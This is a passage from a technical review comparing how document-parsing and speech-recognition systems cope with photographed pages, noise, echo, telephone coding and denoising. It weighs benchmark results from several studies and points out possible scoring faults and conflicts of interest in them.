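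Simulated tests are still useful for choosing between models, within limits. Across the 58 models in PureDocBench, those that lost more points on pages with simulated damage also tended to lose more on photographed pages, with a correlation of about 0.56. There were many exceptions, such as WeVisDoc-2B, which lost only 2.75 points on simulated damage but 13.40 on photographs.

### Real5-OmniDocBench and its winner

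For Real5-OmniDocBench, Cui and colleagues printed all 1,355 pages of OmniDocBench version 1.5 and captured each page in five ways. They scanned it and photographed it under four conditions: warped by folding, rolling or crumpling, displayed on a screen, in poor or uneven light, and at an angle. Each of the five conditions has five variants. For example, the scans include slanted, stapled and bound pages. They took the photographs with phones from Apple, Xiaomi and OPPO.

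The results do not include scores for the clean originals, so the scans are the best available baseline. The table gives scores for some of the 20 systems on the scans and on the angled photographs, which Cui and colleagues call "skew".

| System | Type | Scan | Skew | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PP-StructureV3 | Older multi-stage tool | 84.68 | 37.98 | −46.70 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | Specialist | 89.59 | 61.28 | −28.31 |
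| PaddleOCR-VL | Specialist | 92.11 | 77.47 | −14.64 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialist | 92.11 | 81.26 | −10.85 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Specialist | 94.74 | 92.66 | −2.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 84.43 | 75.00 | −9.43 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | General | 89.47 | 89.45 | −0.02 |

PP-StructureV3 did worse on every part of the task. Its text error rose from 0.094 to 0.557, its reading order error rose from 0.092 to 0.417, and its table score fell from 79.06 to 25.27. A failure in the layout step that carried through to every later step would produce this pattern. Cui and colleagues attribute the decline to rule-based layout analysis, which works poorly at large angles.

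PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a parser with 0.9 billion parameters, came first on Real5-OmniDocBench with an overall score of 93.19. Baidu's PaddlePaddle team created both the parser and the benchmark. Cui and colleagues conclude that compact specialists "consistently outperform much larger generalist models under physical stress". On the real pages of PureDocBench, however, the same parser scored 54.24 and came 39th out of 58.

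The two benchmarks' robustness results differ less than these rankings suggest. In the Real5 results, the six general models lost 2.1 points on average between the scanned pages and the skewed photographs, while the 12 specialist vision-language models lost 12.2. Only two specialists, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 and 1.6, beat Gemini-3 Pro on the skewed photographs. The claim about compact specialists therefore holds for Baidu's two newest parsers but not for specialists in general. On PureDocBench, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 lost 10.22 points between the clean and real pages, slightly less than the average model. Its low rank there is therefore not a sign of fragility and comes mainly from its clean score of 64.46, which was already more than 4 points below average.

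Training is one likely reason the parser does so well on one set of pages and so poorly on the other. OmniDocBench has been public since 2024, long enough for developers to tune their parsers to it. Baidu has also prepared its newer versions for the conditions that Real5 tests. The original PaddleOCR-VL scored 14.64 points lower on skewed pages than on scanned ones, but version 1.5, with the same number of parameters, scored only 1.77 points lower. A company that photographs similar pages would benefit from this improvement, but it doesn't show how the parser copes with unfamiliar pages.

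The PureDocBench team generated its pages from scratch, which reduces the risk that a model has already seen the answers. The pages also differ in shape from those of Cui and colleagues, who printed theirs on A3 and A4 paper, which is 1.4 times as long as it is wide. About a third of PureDocBench's pages (492 of 1,475) are more than twice as long as they are wide. A parser designed for office pages might do badly on these even if it hasn't memorised anything.

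Both benchmarks calculate the overall score with the same formula, so the formula can't explain the gap, but the way the PureDocBench team ran the parser might. Cai and colleagues list the older PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 at 73.01 on PureDocBench's clean pages, 8.55 points above the PureDocBench team's score for version 1.6. On OmniDocBench, version 1.6 scores higher. Their table scores on PureDocBench are almost the same (82.12 and 82.70), but the newer version has a much higher text error (0.432 against 0.266). A parser that had become worse at reading would probably do worse on tables too, so the cause seems more likely to be an output setting or text that the scoring program failed to match. Someone should rerun the test before buyers draw conclusions from that score.

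A benchmark's makers can also influence its results. Cui and colleagues checked for captures on which a whole group of models failed, and retook the unreadable ones. This is sensible quality control, but it removes some of the worst photographs, which PureDocBench kept. They also chose which rival models to include and how to run them. Wild-OmniDocBench, another photographed version of OmniDocBench, offers a partial check. In Cai and colleagues' results on it, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 leads MinerU2.5-Pro by 0.03 points, compared with 4.23 on Real5. Cai and colleagues are not neutral either, since they built TeleOCR, which ranks first in their table with 88.53. Different photographs could also explain part of the gap between the two leads.

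Together, the three benchmarks support the claim that general models usually lose less accuracy than specialists when a page is photographed, but the losses vary widely within each group. In DocPTBench, the edit distance for English pages rose by 3.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 33.1 for Kimi-VL, both general models. The Real5 results show that a small specialist can become robust to tilt on familiar kinds of page. The benchmarks don't establish which parser would be most accurate on a particular company's photographs. Testing the parsers on a few hundred of the company's own pages would provide better evidence than any of these rankings.

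### Flattening the page

Dewarping software estimates where each point of the flat page appears in the photograph, then rebuilds the flat page from the pixels at those points. Du and colleagues ran all their photographed pages through a commercial dewarping service and retested the same models. The table gives edit distances for English pages, multiplied by 100; lower is better. The last two columns show how much of the loss dewarping recovered.

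| Model | Original | Photographed | Dewarped | Recovered, English | Recovered, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 | 80% | 69% |
| MonkeyOCR | 14.6 | 46.4 | 18.8 | 87% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 79% | 61% |
| olmOCR2 | 16.1 | 27.8 | 17.5 | 88% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 38% | 34% |

For these specialists, dewarping recovered most of the loss on English pages. Cai and colleagues likewise found that dewarping alone substantially improved multi-stage parsers on Wild-OmniDocBench. DeepSeek-OCR, which reads the page in a single pass, benefited about as much as the parsers that cut the page into boxes, so curved and slanted text evidently causes trouble even without a layout detector.

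Recovery was lower on Chinese pages for every model in the table. Chinese characters have more strokes in the same space, so the blur that remains after flattening may do more harm, although Du and colleagues didn't test this. They attribute the remaining gap to uneven light and motion blur, which flattening can't repair. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the causes. According to its listing, the dewarping service crops and enhances images, so it may have adjusted more than the geometry. GLM-4.5v, a general model, even did slightly better on the dewarped English pages than on the originals (23.9 against 25.5, where lower is better). The results also combine simulated and real photographs, and dewarping may work better on one than on the other.

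### Training on damaged pages

Developers can also train a parser on damaged pages so that it needs no separate flattening step. TeleOCR's training included 2 million synthetic photographs that taught it the shape of distorted pages and regions. It still lost 18.08 points on PureDocBench's real pages, more than the average multi-stage parser did. The loss might have been larger without those photographs, but there is no version trained without them to compare it with.

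WeVisDoc allows a better comparison because Yu and colleagues built it from Qwen3-VL, and PureDocBench has scores for both models. WeVisDoc's training pages included simulated creases, curved paper, shadows, photocopying and moiré.

| Model | Clean | Real | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.04 | 59.61 | 12.43 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | 79.59 | 69.14 | 10.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.37 | 54.09 | 12.28 |
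| WeVisDoc-2B | 79.08 | 65.68 | 13.40 |

Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 9.5 points on real pages and 7.6 points on clean ones, so the gap between them shrank by only about 2 points. For the smaller model, the gap grew by about a point. Most of the benefit came from better parsing in general rather than greater robustness. Users of photographed pages still benefit, since they care about the final accuracy.

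Yu and colleagues also report that the second stage of training added 4.03 points on real pages for the larger model. That stage combined new examples with a different mix of old ones, so, as they acknowledge, the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. These gains may be larger than a company would see on its own documents, because WeVisDoc's synthetic training pages come from HTML, as PureDocBench's do, and the team drew on PureDocBench when organising its simulated damage.

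Neither method fully closes the gap, but dewarping is easier for an operator to try because it works with an existing parser. It seems most worthwhile for specialist parsers whose scores drop sharply on photographs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gain of 1.3 points on English pages may not justify an extra step that could distort a flat page. If users have a scanner, asking them for a scan is probably better. PP-StructureV3 scored 47 points higher on scans than on angled photographs of the same pages, even though some of the scans were slanted, stapled or of low quality.

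## Speech with noise, echo, telephone lines and gaps

A bad recording of a call is harder to replace than a bad scan, because the caller has usually hung up by the time anyone reads the transcript. Speech systems therefore have to work with the audio they receive. Most recognisers first convert the sound into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy each frequency range contains in every hundredth of a second. Vowels appear as strong bands at low frequencies, and consonants such as "s" and "f" appear as short, faint patches at higher frequencies.

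### What the damage does to the sound

Additive noise, such as the hum of a fan, fills in the faint parts of the spectrogram. The usual measure of it is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

An SNR of 20 dB means that the speech has, on average over the recording, 100 times the power of the noise. An "f" may have only a hundredth of the power of the vowel next to it, which makes it about as strong as the noise at 20 dB. As the SNR falls, the noise therefore masks consonants before it masks vowels.

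Competing talkers cause a further problem. A recogniser can learn to filter out the sound of a fan, but a second voice has the same kinds of vowels and consonants as the first. Even if every word is audible, the transcript may contain the wrong person's words or mix the two speakers' sentences.

Reverberation smears the spectrogram along the time axis, because echoes of each sound arrive during the next one. The usual measure is the reverberation time, RT60, the time sound in a room takes to fall by 60 dB. In a room with an RT60 of 0.8 seconds, an echo loses only 7.5 dB in a tenth of a second. If a vowel's echo starts out as strong as the vowel, it still has about 18 times the power of an "f" that follows a tenth of a second later.

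Echoes interfere more with speech as the speaker moves away from the microphone. Sound that travels straight from the mouth to the microphone loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the echoes are about equally strong throughout a room. When a speaker moves from one metre away to four, the direct sound therefore loses about 12 dB relative to the echoes. Turning up the microphone doesn't help, because it amplifies the direct sound and the echoes equally.

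Telephone coding removes the high frequencies and also represents the remaining sound less precisely. G.711, the standard for landlines and many internet calls, rounds each sample to one of 256 levels. GSM, the older mobile system, sends a compact description of the voice at about a fifth of G.711's data rate. This works better for one clear voice than for speech with background sound.

Clipping happens when speech is too loud for the recording equipment, which flattens the peaks of the sound wave. This adds new frequencies at multiples of those in the voice, and some of them overlap the frequencies of consonants. The distortion occurs only during speech, so software can't learn its pattern from the pauses, as it can with the noise of a fan.

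### The same sentences, damaged in six ways

WildASR, the test set that Tay and colleagues released in March 2026, measures most of these effects with matched pairs of original and damaged recordings. The originals are sentences read aloud (from FLEURS, a public test set) and conversations, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The damaged versions simulate rooms with an RT60 of 0.4 to 1.6 seconds, microphones 4 to 16 metres away, both telephone codes, and heavy clipping. A sixth version inserts short bursts of steady noise between fragments of speech.

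The seven systems tested were OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and GPT-4o Transcribe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1. On clean read speech, their error rate averaged 5.7% across the four languages. The table shows word error rates for English and character error rates for the other languages, in percent. The second column shows the median of the seven systems, which is less sensitive to one bad result, and the other columns show averages.

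| Condition | English, read | English, read (median) | English, conversation | Chinese, conversation | Japanese, conversation | Korean, conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 4.1 | 3.6 | 19.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Reverberation | 9.5 | 5.1 | 31.9 | 25.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 |
| Distance | 15.8 | 6.5 | 26.0 | 23.1 | 33.7 | 40.1 |
| Landline coding (G.711) | 10.4 | 4.2 | 20.5 | 16.9 | 29.1 | 24.8 |
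| Mobile coding (GSM) | 5.2 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 47.6 |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 8.5 | 30.6 | 37.3 | 52.0 | 46.6 |
| Noise-filled gaps | 6.7 | 5.5 | 87.6 | 24.9 | 138.7 | 140.5 |

Much of the loss of accuracy on English read speech comes from individual systems. On distant speech, Nova 2 had an error rate of 71.0%, while the other six systems averaged 6.6%. Landline coding looks harmful only because Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 48.3% with it, while the other six systems' error rates rose by about 0.3 percentage points.

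The Qwen2-Audio figure is odd, because the same model had an error rate of only 8.8% with GSM, which discards more of the signal. A few transcripts that ran on far longer than the speech might explain this. Tay and colleagues include an example of a failed telephone transcript that repeats the tag "[sigh]" instead of the speaker's words. Each system could write up to 2,048 tokens per recording, or about as many words as 100 ordinary sentences. One transcript of that length in about every 240 sentences would be enough to add the 42.5 points.

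How well a system handles degraded audio in one language does not reliably predict how well it will in another. Echo raised Qwen2-Audio's error rate from 9.1% to 11.1% on read Chinese, but from 10.9% to 46.2% on read Japanese. A company with callers in both languages therefore needs to test both.

Tay and colleagues also asked people to transcribe samples from WildASR, and the average human error rate was 4.7%. The speech is therefore mostly intelligible, and the systems' failures are not simply a result of missing sound. But the comparison between people and systems is rough, because the researchers had already removed unintelligible recordings and don't state how many samples people transcribed. They also don't break the human error rate down by condition, so it is unclear how people would do on clipped conversation, for example.

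The speaker can affect accuracy as much as the room does. Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 21.7% on real children's speech, compared with 3.7% on computer-generated child speech. Even Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the seven systems, had an error rate of 18.2% on the real children. Tay and colleagues found that the speech synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, imitated children's pitch but not their hesitations and unsteady articulation. The artificial recordings were probably cleaner too, so the voices may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a company that tests a homework helper on synthetic child speech would badly underestimate its errors.

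Tay and colleagues work for Boson AI, a voice-AI company with an interest in showing that speech recognition still needs improvement. They have published the test set and code, so others can check the results. Several of the systems have successors, including Nova-3 and Scribe v2, so some of the figures may describe products that are no longer sold.

### Short gaps in a conversation

Tay and colleagues inserted three or five noise-filled gaps of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds into each recording. Although the gaps cover none of the words, they added 2.5 points to the error rate on English read speech and 67.7 points on English conversation.

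The Japanese and Korean rates of about 140% mean that the systems wrote a great deal that nobody said. This probably also happened in English, where the average was just below 100%.

Conversation probably suffers more because replies are often short. Five gaps of 0.4 seconds add two seconds of noise, which lengthens a ten-second sentence by a fifth but triples the length of a one-second reply, making it two-thirds noise. A short reply also gives the recogniser little context to limit what could plausibly fill a gap, and each invented sentence raises the error rate more because the reply has few words.

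One or two systems might also account for much of the increase, as with landline coding. Tay and colleagues break the results down by system and language only for read speech, so the English figure can't be checked in the same way. They report that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on conversation with gaps averaged 61.2% over the four languages, compared with about 98% for all seven systems. The problem therefore isn't confined to the weakest models, although a typical system probably wouldn't lose 67.7 points.

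Gaps of this kind are common. For example, a caller may pause to find a reference number, and many telephone networks fill the pause with faint artificial noise so that the line doesn't sound disconnected. An operator who tests only on continuous speech would miss the effect.

### Evidence of tolerance

Other tests had better results, at least for background noise. In *Omnilingual ASR*, Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) describe a family of speech recognisers from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. They used software to estimate the background noise in their development recordings, sorted the recordings by noise level, and compared the character error rates of the two largest models. Errors were highest and most variable in the noisiest 1% of recordings. In the next-noisiest 4%, the better model had an error rate of 10% or less, both for languages with little training data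 and for those with a lot. Error rates barely changed from there to the cleanest recordings.

This is a developer's own test, and the noisy and clean recordings contain different sentences by different speakers. Severe noise is also rare in that collection, which may not resemble a call centre. Another experiment by Keren and colleagues suggests where the tolerance comes from. They trained a smaller model on all their sources except FLEURS, then tested it on FLEURS. Its character error rate was 21.0%, compared with 12.0% for a model trained on all the sources. A model trained on a single source that covered the same languages but had less varied audio did much worse, at 35.7%. Some of the difference comes from the amount of training material, but recognisers seem to perform best on recordings like those they were trained on.

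*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) tested five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 matched pairs of clean and echoing speech. The clean recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and the echoing versions were the same recordings with a room's acoustic response added.

| Whisper model | Clean WER (%) | Added by echo | Clean character error rate (%) | Added by echo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
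| Tiny | 54.88 | 15.50 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| Base | 46.50 | 11.44 | 3.08 | 1.80 |
| Small | 35.88 | 7.44 | 2.05 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 30.06 | 5.94 | 1.90 | 0.48 |
| Large-v3 | 29.00 | 2.31 | 3.07 | 1.44 |

Goswami concludes that larger models lose less accuracy to echo. However, the word error rates on clean speech look wrong. Nearly every wrong word contains at least one wrong character, and an English word with its space averages five or six characters, so a word error rate of 29% should come with a character error rate of at least 5%, but the table shows 3.07%. A scoring fault, such as leaving punctuation attached to words, could cause this. It would affect the clean and echoing versions alike, so it may largely cancel out when their error rates are compared. Measured by character error rate, though, the increase in errors from echo shrinks with model size only up to the medium model, then triples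 for large-v3.

The 2.31 points for large-v3 are close to the result in WildASR, where echo added 2.6 points to the same model's error rate on English read speech. It seems reasonable to expect the error rate of Whisper's largest version to rise by two or three points when it transcribes someone reading aloud in an echoing room. Its advantage over the smallest models is also too large to dismiss, which matters to anyone who wants to run a small recogniser on a phone.

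Models can score misleadingly well on recordings from public test sets. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silenced the numbers in such recordings and found that the highest-scoring open models often wrote the missing numbers anyway. The models had apparently learned to associate the sound of those recordings with their published transcripts. Several models still did this after the researchers added noise or echo. A test that uses degraded LibriSpeech recordings may therefore measure some memorization along with robustness. Lebryk and colleagues didn't test FLEURS, so it is unclear how far this affects WildASR.

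*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by keeping its recordings private. In July 2026 it reported results on real English recordings for about 40 recognisers, including newer products than those in WildASR. The table shows the range for the ten best recognisers overall and the median for all those tested.

| Recording | Ten best systems, WER (%) | Median system, WER (%) |
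| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech over music | 2.63–3.96 | 4.84 |
| Speech over noise | 12.46–19.51 | 20.45 |
| Conversation | 6.45–8.76 | 9.64 |

Ayllon and colleagues suggest that recognisers can separate a voice from music but not from babble, because babble contains speech. This fits the mechanics above, but their noise category also includes traffic, and they don't report figures for each kind of noise. The noisy clips have no clean versions, so some may contain speech that is harder to recognise even without the noise. The researchers work for Hume AI, another voice-AI company, although ElevenLabs got the best overall score.

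These tests appear to conflict mostly because they varied different things. Keren and colleagues measured speech with noise underneath the words, a condition WildASR does not include. Their flat curve describes the quieter 95% of their recordings. Ayllon and colleagues deliberately picked noisy clips, which may resemble the other 5%, and counted wrong words rather than wrong characters, which usually gives a higher figure. Goswami used audiobook readers, and WildASR also found small losses for most systems on that kind of speaker. A buyer can probably rely on a current recogniser for one person reading or dictating in moderate noise. The evidence is much less reassuring for casual conversation, loud chatter or recordings with gaps.

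### Writing over silence

Whisper and similar recognisers sometimes produce text that was never spoken, for much the same reason that vision-language models make similar errors. When the audio is silent or ambiguous, they rely on patterns learned from their training text. The result is fluent because each new token also has to fit the words already written. An older design, which labels each short slice of sound with a character or a blank, can more easily return blanks for silence.

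Speech that stops abruptly causes similar errors. In one WildASR example, the recording ends after "so Putin took the", but the transcript adds 16 invented words, ending with "could handle whatever we threw at him", which gives a WER of 400%. Tay and colleagues point out the risk for voice assistants that act on commands, since one added word turns "delete" into "delete all".

A very high WER doesn't always mean that the system invented speech. One system answered a recording of the word "Yeah" with a 16-word apology for being unable to listen to audio, which gives a WER of 1,600%. The apology is useless as a transcript, but a reader can see that something went wrong.

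A transcript with a low WER can also contain serious errors, such as "can't" in place of "can". In one WildASR recording with noise-filled gaps, a news report of a car bomb, "Gaziantep" was transcribed as "geyve tepe". This counts as two errors in a 23-word sentence, but it changes the reported location of the attack.

To catch such cases, Tay and colleagues also report a hallucination error rate, which estimates how often a transcript has a meaning that the audio doesn't support. Either rate can be much higher than the other. When speakers mixed Chinese with English, Nova 2 had an ordinary error rate of 33.7% and a hallucination error rate of 68.4%. On very short Japanese recordings, Whisper's rates were 154.1% and 9.4%. Whisper's results could come from a few extremely long invented passages, and Nova 2's from many small changes of meaning.

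A 2024 study of Whisper by Koenecke and colleagues made invented speech widely known. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the study found unsupported content in about 1% of transcripts, and that roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. Unsupported content was more common in recordings with long pauses. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that such pauses are a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, so the errors disproportionately affect people who already have difficulty speaking.

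Later researchers have tested recordings with no speech. The correct transcript is then empty and WER would require dividing by zero, so researchers usually measure the share of recordings for which the model writes any text. In a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. Common inventions included subtitle phrases, repeated acknowledgements and markers for applause. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, June 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for the same model. The two teams used different recordings, and Barański's team found that the rate varies with a recording's length, so the higher figure doesn't show that the problem has grown. Neither figure can be compared with the 1% from 2024, which came from recordings of people talking.

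Researchers can now suppress much of the invented text without retraining the model. Aparin and colleagues found that Whisper's internal activations, the numbers its encoder computes from the audio, differ measurably between recordings that trigger invented text and those that don't. Shifting the activations away from the pattern associated with invented text reduced the share of speechless recordings for which the larger model wrote text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Without this shift, the small model wrote text for 72.63% of the recordings, fewer than the larger one, so greater size didn't protect against this problem as it seems to against echo.

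Newer products still hallucinate. On very short English recordings in WildASR, the hallucination error rate was 21.4% for Whisper, 20.5% for GPT-4o Transcribe and 27.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper may have inherited the fault from Whisper, since *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* notes that developers trained both on transcripts generated by Whisper.

### Several people at once

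WildASR doesn't cover people talking over each other, which Tay and colleagues list as a gap. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026) reports error rates for overlapping speech from a competition to transcribe smart-glasses recordings. Its character error rate also penalises words credited to the wrong speaker or the wrong time. In two-person conversations, this rate averaged 8.6% when speakers overlapped for up to 5% of the session and 14.2% when they overlapped for more than 15%. It rose more steeply with overlap in larger meetings.

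These sessions aren't matched pairs, and people who interrupt each other may also talk faster, so overlap may not account for all of the 5.6-point increase. But that increase is averaged over whole sessions, and the effect during overlap could be much larger. If overlap took up a fifth of the busier sessions and caused all the extra errors, the error rate during overlap would be roughly 30 points higher.

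Training on overlapping speech can create a new kind of error. *Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* (2026) reports that a model trained this way tended to fill overlapping stretches with repeated listener responses such as "yes". It still did this after the researchers deleted these responses from the training transcripts. They suggest that the model can detect that two people are speaking but can't make out the words, since a distant voice under a nearer one may be unintelligible even to a person. Listeners often murmur agreement in such places, so "yes" is a good guess. In meeting minutes, though, this error could show someone agreeing to a proposal when they had said something else.

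## Denoising, segmentation and prompts in speech systems

Speech systems process a recording in several steps to produce a transcript, and some errors come from steps meant to improve the result. Operators can change or switch off most of these steps, so such errors are easier to avoid than those caused by a noisy room or a bad connection.

### From microphone to transcript

| Step | What it does | Errors it can add |
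| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise suppression | Turns down sound that doesn't resemble speech | Weakened consonants, distorted voices |
| Resampling | Converts the audio to the rate the recogniser expects | Missing or misplaced high frequencies |
| Speech detection | Picks out the stretches that contain speech | Clipped words, or noise passed on as speech |
| Segmentation | Cuts long recordings into pieces | Split words, lost context, words dropped or repeated at the joins |
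| Speaker labelling | Assigns each stretch to a speaker | Words credited to the wrong person |
| Recognition | Writes the words | Wrong, missing or invented words |
| Text clean-up | Adds punctuation, formats numbers, removes hesitations | Changed numbers, deleted corrections |

Noise suppression often begins before the application receives any sound. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) describes this in recordings made with EkaScribe, a note-taking product for doctors. Most of its users record on non-mobile devices with a single microphone, and the operating system often applies noise suppression or echo cancellation by default. This processing is meant to make calls sound better to people, and it happens without the user's knowledge, like image resizing in an upload portal.

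Resampling audio to 16,000 samples a second does little harm if the software first filters out frequencies above 8,000 hertz, the highest that rate can represent. Without the filter, the part of an "s" at 10,000 hertz reappears at 6,000 hertz, where it can mask other sounds.

A strict threshold makes a speech detector cut off the quiet beginnings of words, while a lenient one lets through noise that the recogniser may transcribe as words nobody said. The detector also needs a rule for how long a pause must last to end an utterance. If the limit is half a second and a caller hesitates for 0.7 seconds in the middle of a reference number, the recogniser receives the number in two fragments.

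Recognisers handle such fragments badly. Tay and colleagues cut recordings off in mid-sentence or mid-word and scored the transcripts against only the words that remained. The seven systems tested had error rates of 10.6% to 38.1% in English and 26.6% to 224.4% in Japanese. There are no scores for the uncut recordings, so it is unclear how much of the error the cuts caused. On complete English utterances of fewer than six words, the error rates were 38.7% to 73.9%. A segmenter that cuts speech too finely can therefore make it harder to recognise.

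Errors at the joins between audio segments barely affect the word error rate, but losing a word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An hour of speech cut every 30 seconds has 119 joins. If one join in five loses or repeats a word, the transcript has about 24 extra errors in roughly 9,000 words, which adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the word error rate.

Speaker labelling software usually groups stretches of speech by how similar the voices sound, so a one-word reply gives it little to compare. The ordinary word error rate doesn't count speaker labels, so a transcript that attributes a patient's "yes" to the doctor can still get a perfect score. *AHELM* (2025), a broad test of audio models, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe and its smaller version often produced incomplete transcripts of sitcom dialogue with long pauses. Whisper-1 transcribed the whole dialogue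 but didn't identify the speakers.

Text clean-up can change the meaning of a correct transcript. If a patient says "two, no, three tablets", software that removes hesitations must keep "three" and drop "two". Tay and colleagues point out that conventions for filler words and partial utterances differ between languages and uses, so there is no single correct transcript.

### How a denoiser decides what to remove

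Many denoisers work on a spectrogram much like the one a recogniser uses. A neural network gives every cell of the grid a number, usually between 0 and 1, and these numbers form the spectral mask. For each cell, the denoiser computes

cleaned strength = mask × noisy strength

and converts the grid back into sound. It reuses the phase of the noisy recording, meaning the alignment of its waves in time, so some of the noise's effect remains.

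A classic rule for setting the mask is S / (S + N), where S and N are the power of the speech and the noise in the cell. For a vowel with 100 times the power of the noise, the mask is 0.99 and the vowel hardly changes. For an "f" as strong as the noise, the mask is 0.5, which cuts the power of that cell to a quarter. An "f" that started with a hundredth of the vowel's power ends up with about a four-hundredth. Neural networks learn their own rules, but faint consonants pose the same problem for them.

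The mask multiplies the speech and the noise in a cell by the same number, so the SNR within the cell doesn't change. The recording as a whole sounds cleaner because the denoiser turns down the cells that hold mostly noise, such as those in the pauses. A recogniser trained on noisy recordings has learned to discount those cells, so it gains little from the denoiser and loses part of the "f".

Training often makes a denoiser more likely to remove details that a speech recogniser uses. MetricGAN+, the denoiser that Chondhekar and colleagues tested, learned to raise software estimates of how good and intelligible speech sounds to people. Those estimates do not directly penalise it for removing such details.

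Even for people, speech that sounds better can be harder to understand. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe noisy English speech and the output of five denoisers, then gave the same recordings to several speech recognisers. The table shows the percentage of words transcribed correctly (100 minus the word error rate) for the noisy originals and two of the denoisers. NCSN++M estimates the clean speech directly, while SGMSE+ generates it step by step, as image generators do with pictures.

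| | Noisy original | NCSN++M | SGMSE+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human listeners | 85.6 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 94.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 |
| Parakeet v2 (NVIDIA) | 95.0 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| wav2vec2 (older) | 70.2 | 81.1 | 68.5 |
| QuartzNet (older) | 58.2 | 71.2 | 59.7 |
| Estimated sound quality, 1 to 5 | 1.91 | 2.80 | 3.46 |

Of the five denoisers, SGMSE+ produced speech with the highest estimated quality, but listeners understood the fewest words in it. The listener results come from only 60 transcripts per condition, but listeners understood fewer words with every denoiser than without one. Whisper and Parakeet also scored lower with all five. De Oliveira and colleagues think this is because the models were trained on plenty of noisy speech but little denoised speech.

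All five denoisers helped QuartzNet and four helped wav2vec2, so the old advice to clean the audio first was right for the recognisers of that time. But QuartzNet's best score with a denoiser was 72.7, well below Whisper's 94.1 on the untouched recordings. An operator with an old recogniser would therefore gain more by replacing it than by adding a denoiser.

### Worse in all 40 combinations

Chondhekar and colleagues measured how denoising with MetricGAN+ affects the transcription of medical speech. They took 500 recordings of mock consultations in Indian English and made nine noisy versions of each, adding hospital background sound, short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, or white noise at three levels each. Four systems transcribed the originals and the noisy versions, with and without denoising. The scoring treated forms such as "5mg" and "five mg" as equivalent.

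Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of system and condition, by between 1.1 and 46.6 points.

| System | Noisy, error rate (%) | Denoised, error rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.82 | 25.83 |
| Parakeet | 10.86 | 16.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.34 | 12.32 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.22 | 9.24 |

Whisper's error rate on the original recordings was about 6.5%. The hospital noise raised it by a little over 2 percentage points, and denoising the noisy recordings raised it by another 17. Denoising also raised the error rate on the originals, which had no added noise, by 1.3 to 3.2 points.

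The largest losses came from white noise, where Gemini's error rate rose from 11.2% to 57.8% at the highest noise level. The median loss over all 40 combinations was 3.3 points, which is a better guide to what a typical operator would see.

The 40 results all come from the same 500 recordings and a single denoiser, so they are much weaker evidence than 40 separate experiments. The noise was synthetic and never louder than the speech, and the recordings had no added echo. The researchers work for EkaCare, the company behind EkaScribe and Parrotlet-a. EkaCare employees acted out the consultations, which may have favoured Parrotlet-a, the most accurate system in every condition. That is a reason to doubt the ranking, but denoising harmed the other companies' systems too. The study did not test how the noise suppression built into operating systems affects transcripts.

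The Hamburg experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues supports the finding with different denoisers. However, all of these denoisers, and apparently MetricGAN+ as well, were trained on VoiceBank, a collection of read sentences. Denoisers with broader training might do less damage.

In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) tested SAM-Audio, a general model that extracts whatever sound a text prompt names, in this case speech. They ran its small version on 929 Bengali clips from YouTube and 824 noisy English recordings, then transcribed the results with five sizes of Whisper. SAM-Audio brought the waveform closer to the clean original in 72% of the English recordings. The word error rate nevertheless rose in all ten combinations of language and Whisper size.

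We can learn little from six of those ten combinations because their error rates were above 100% before any processing. On the English recordings, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 119%, while the much smaller base model had 10.5%. A fault in the set-up, such as the wrong language setting, seems more likely than a real difference of that size. In the four combinations with usable baselines, separation raised the error rate by 8.8 to 11.5 percentage points. For example, the base model's error rate on English rose from 10.5% to 21.7%.

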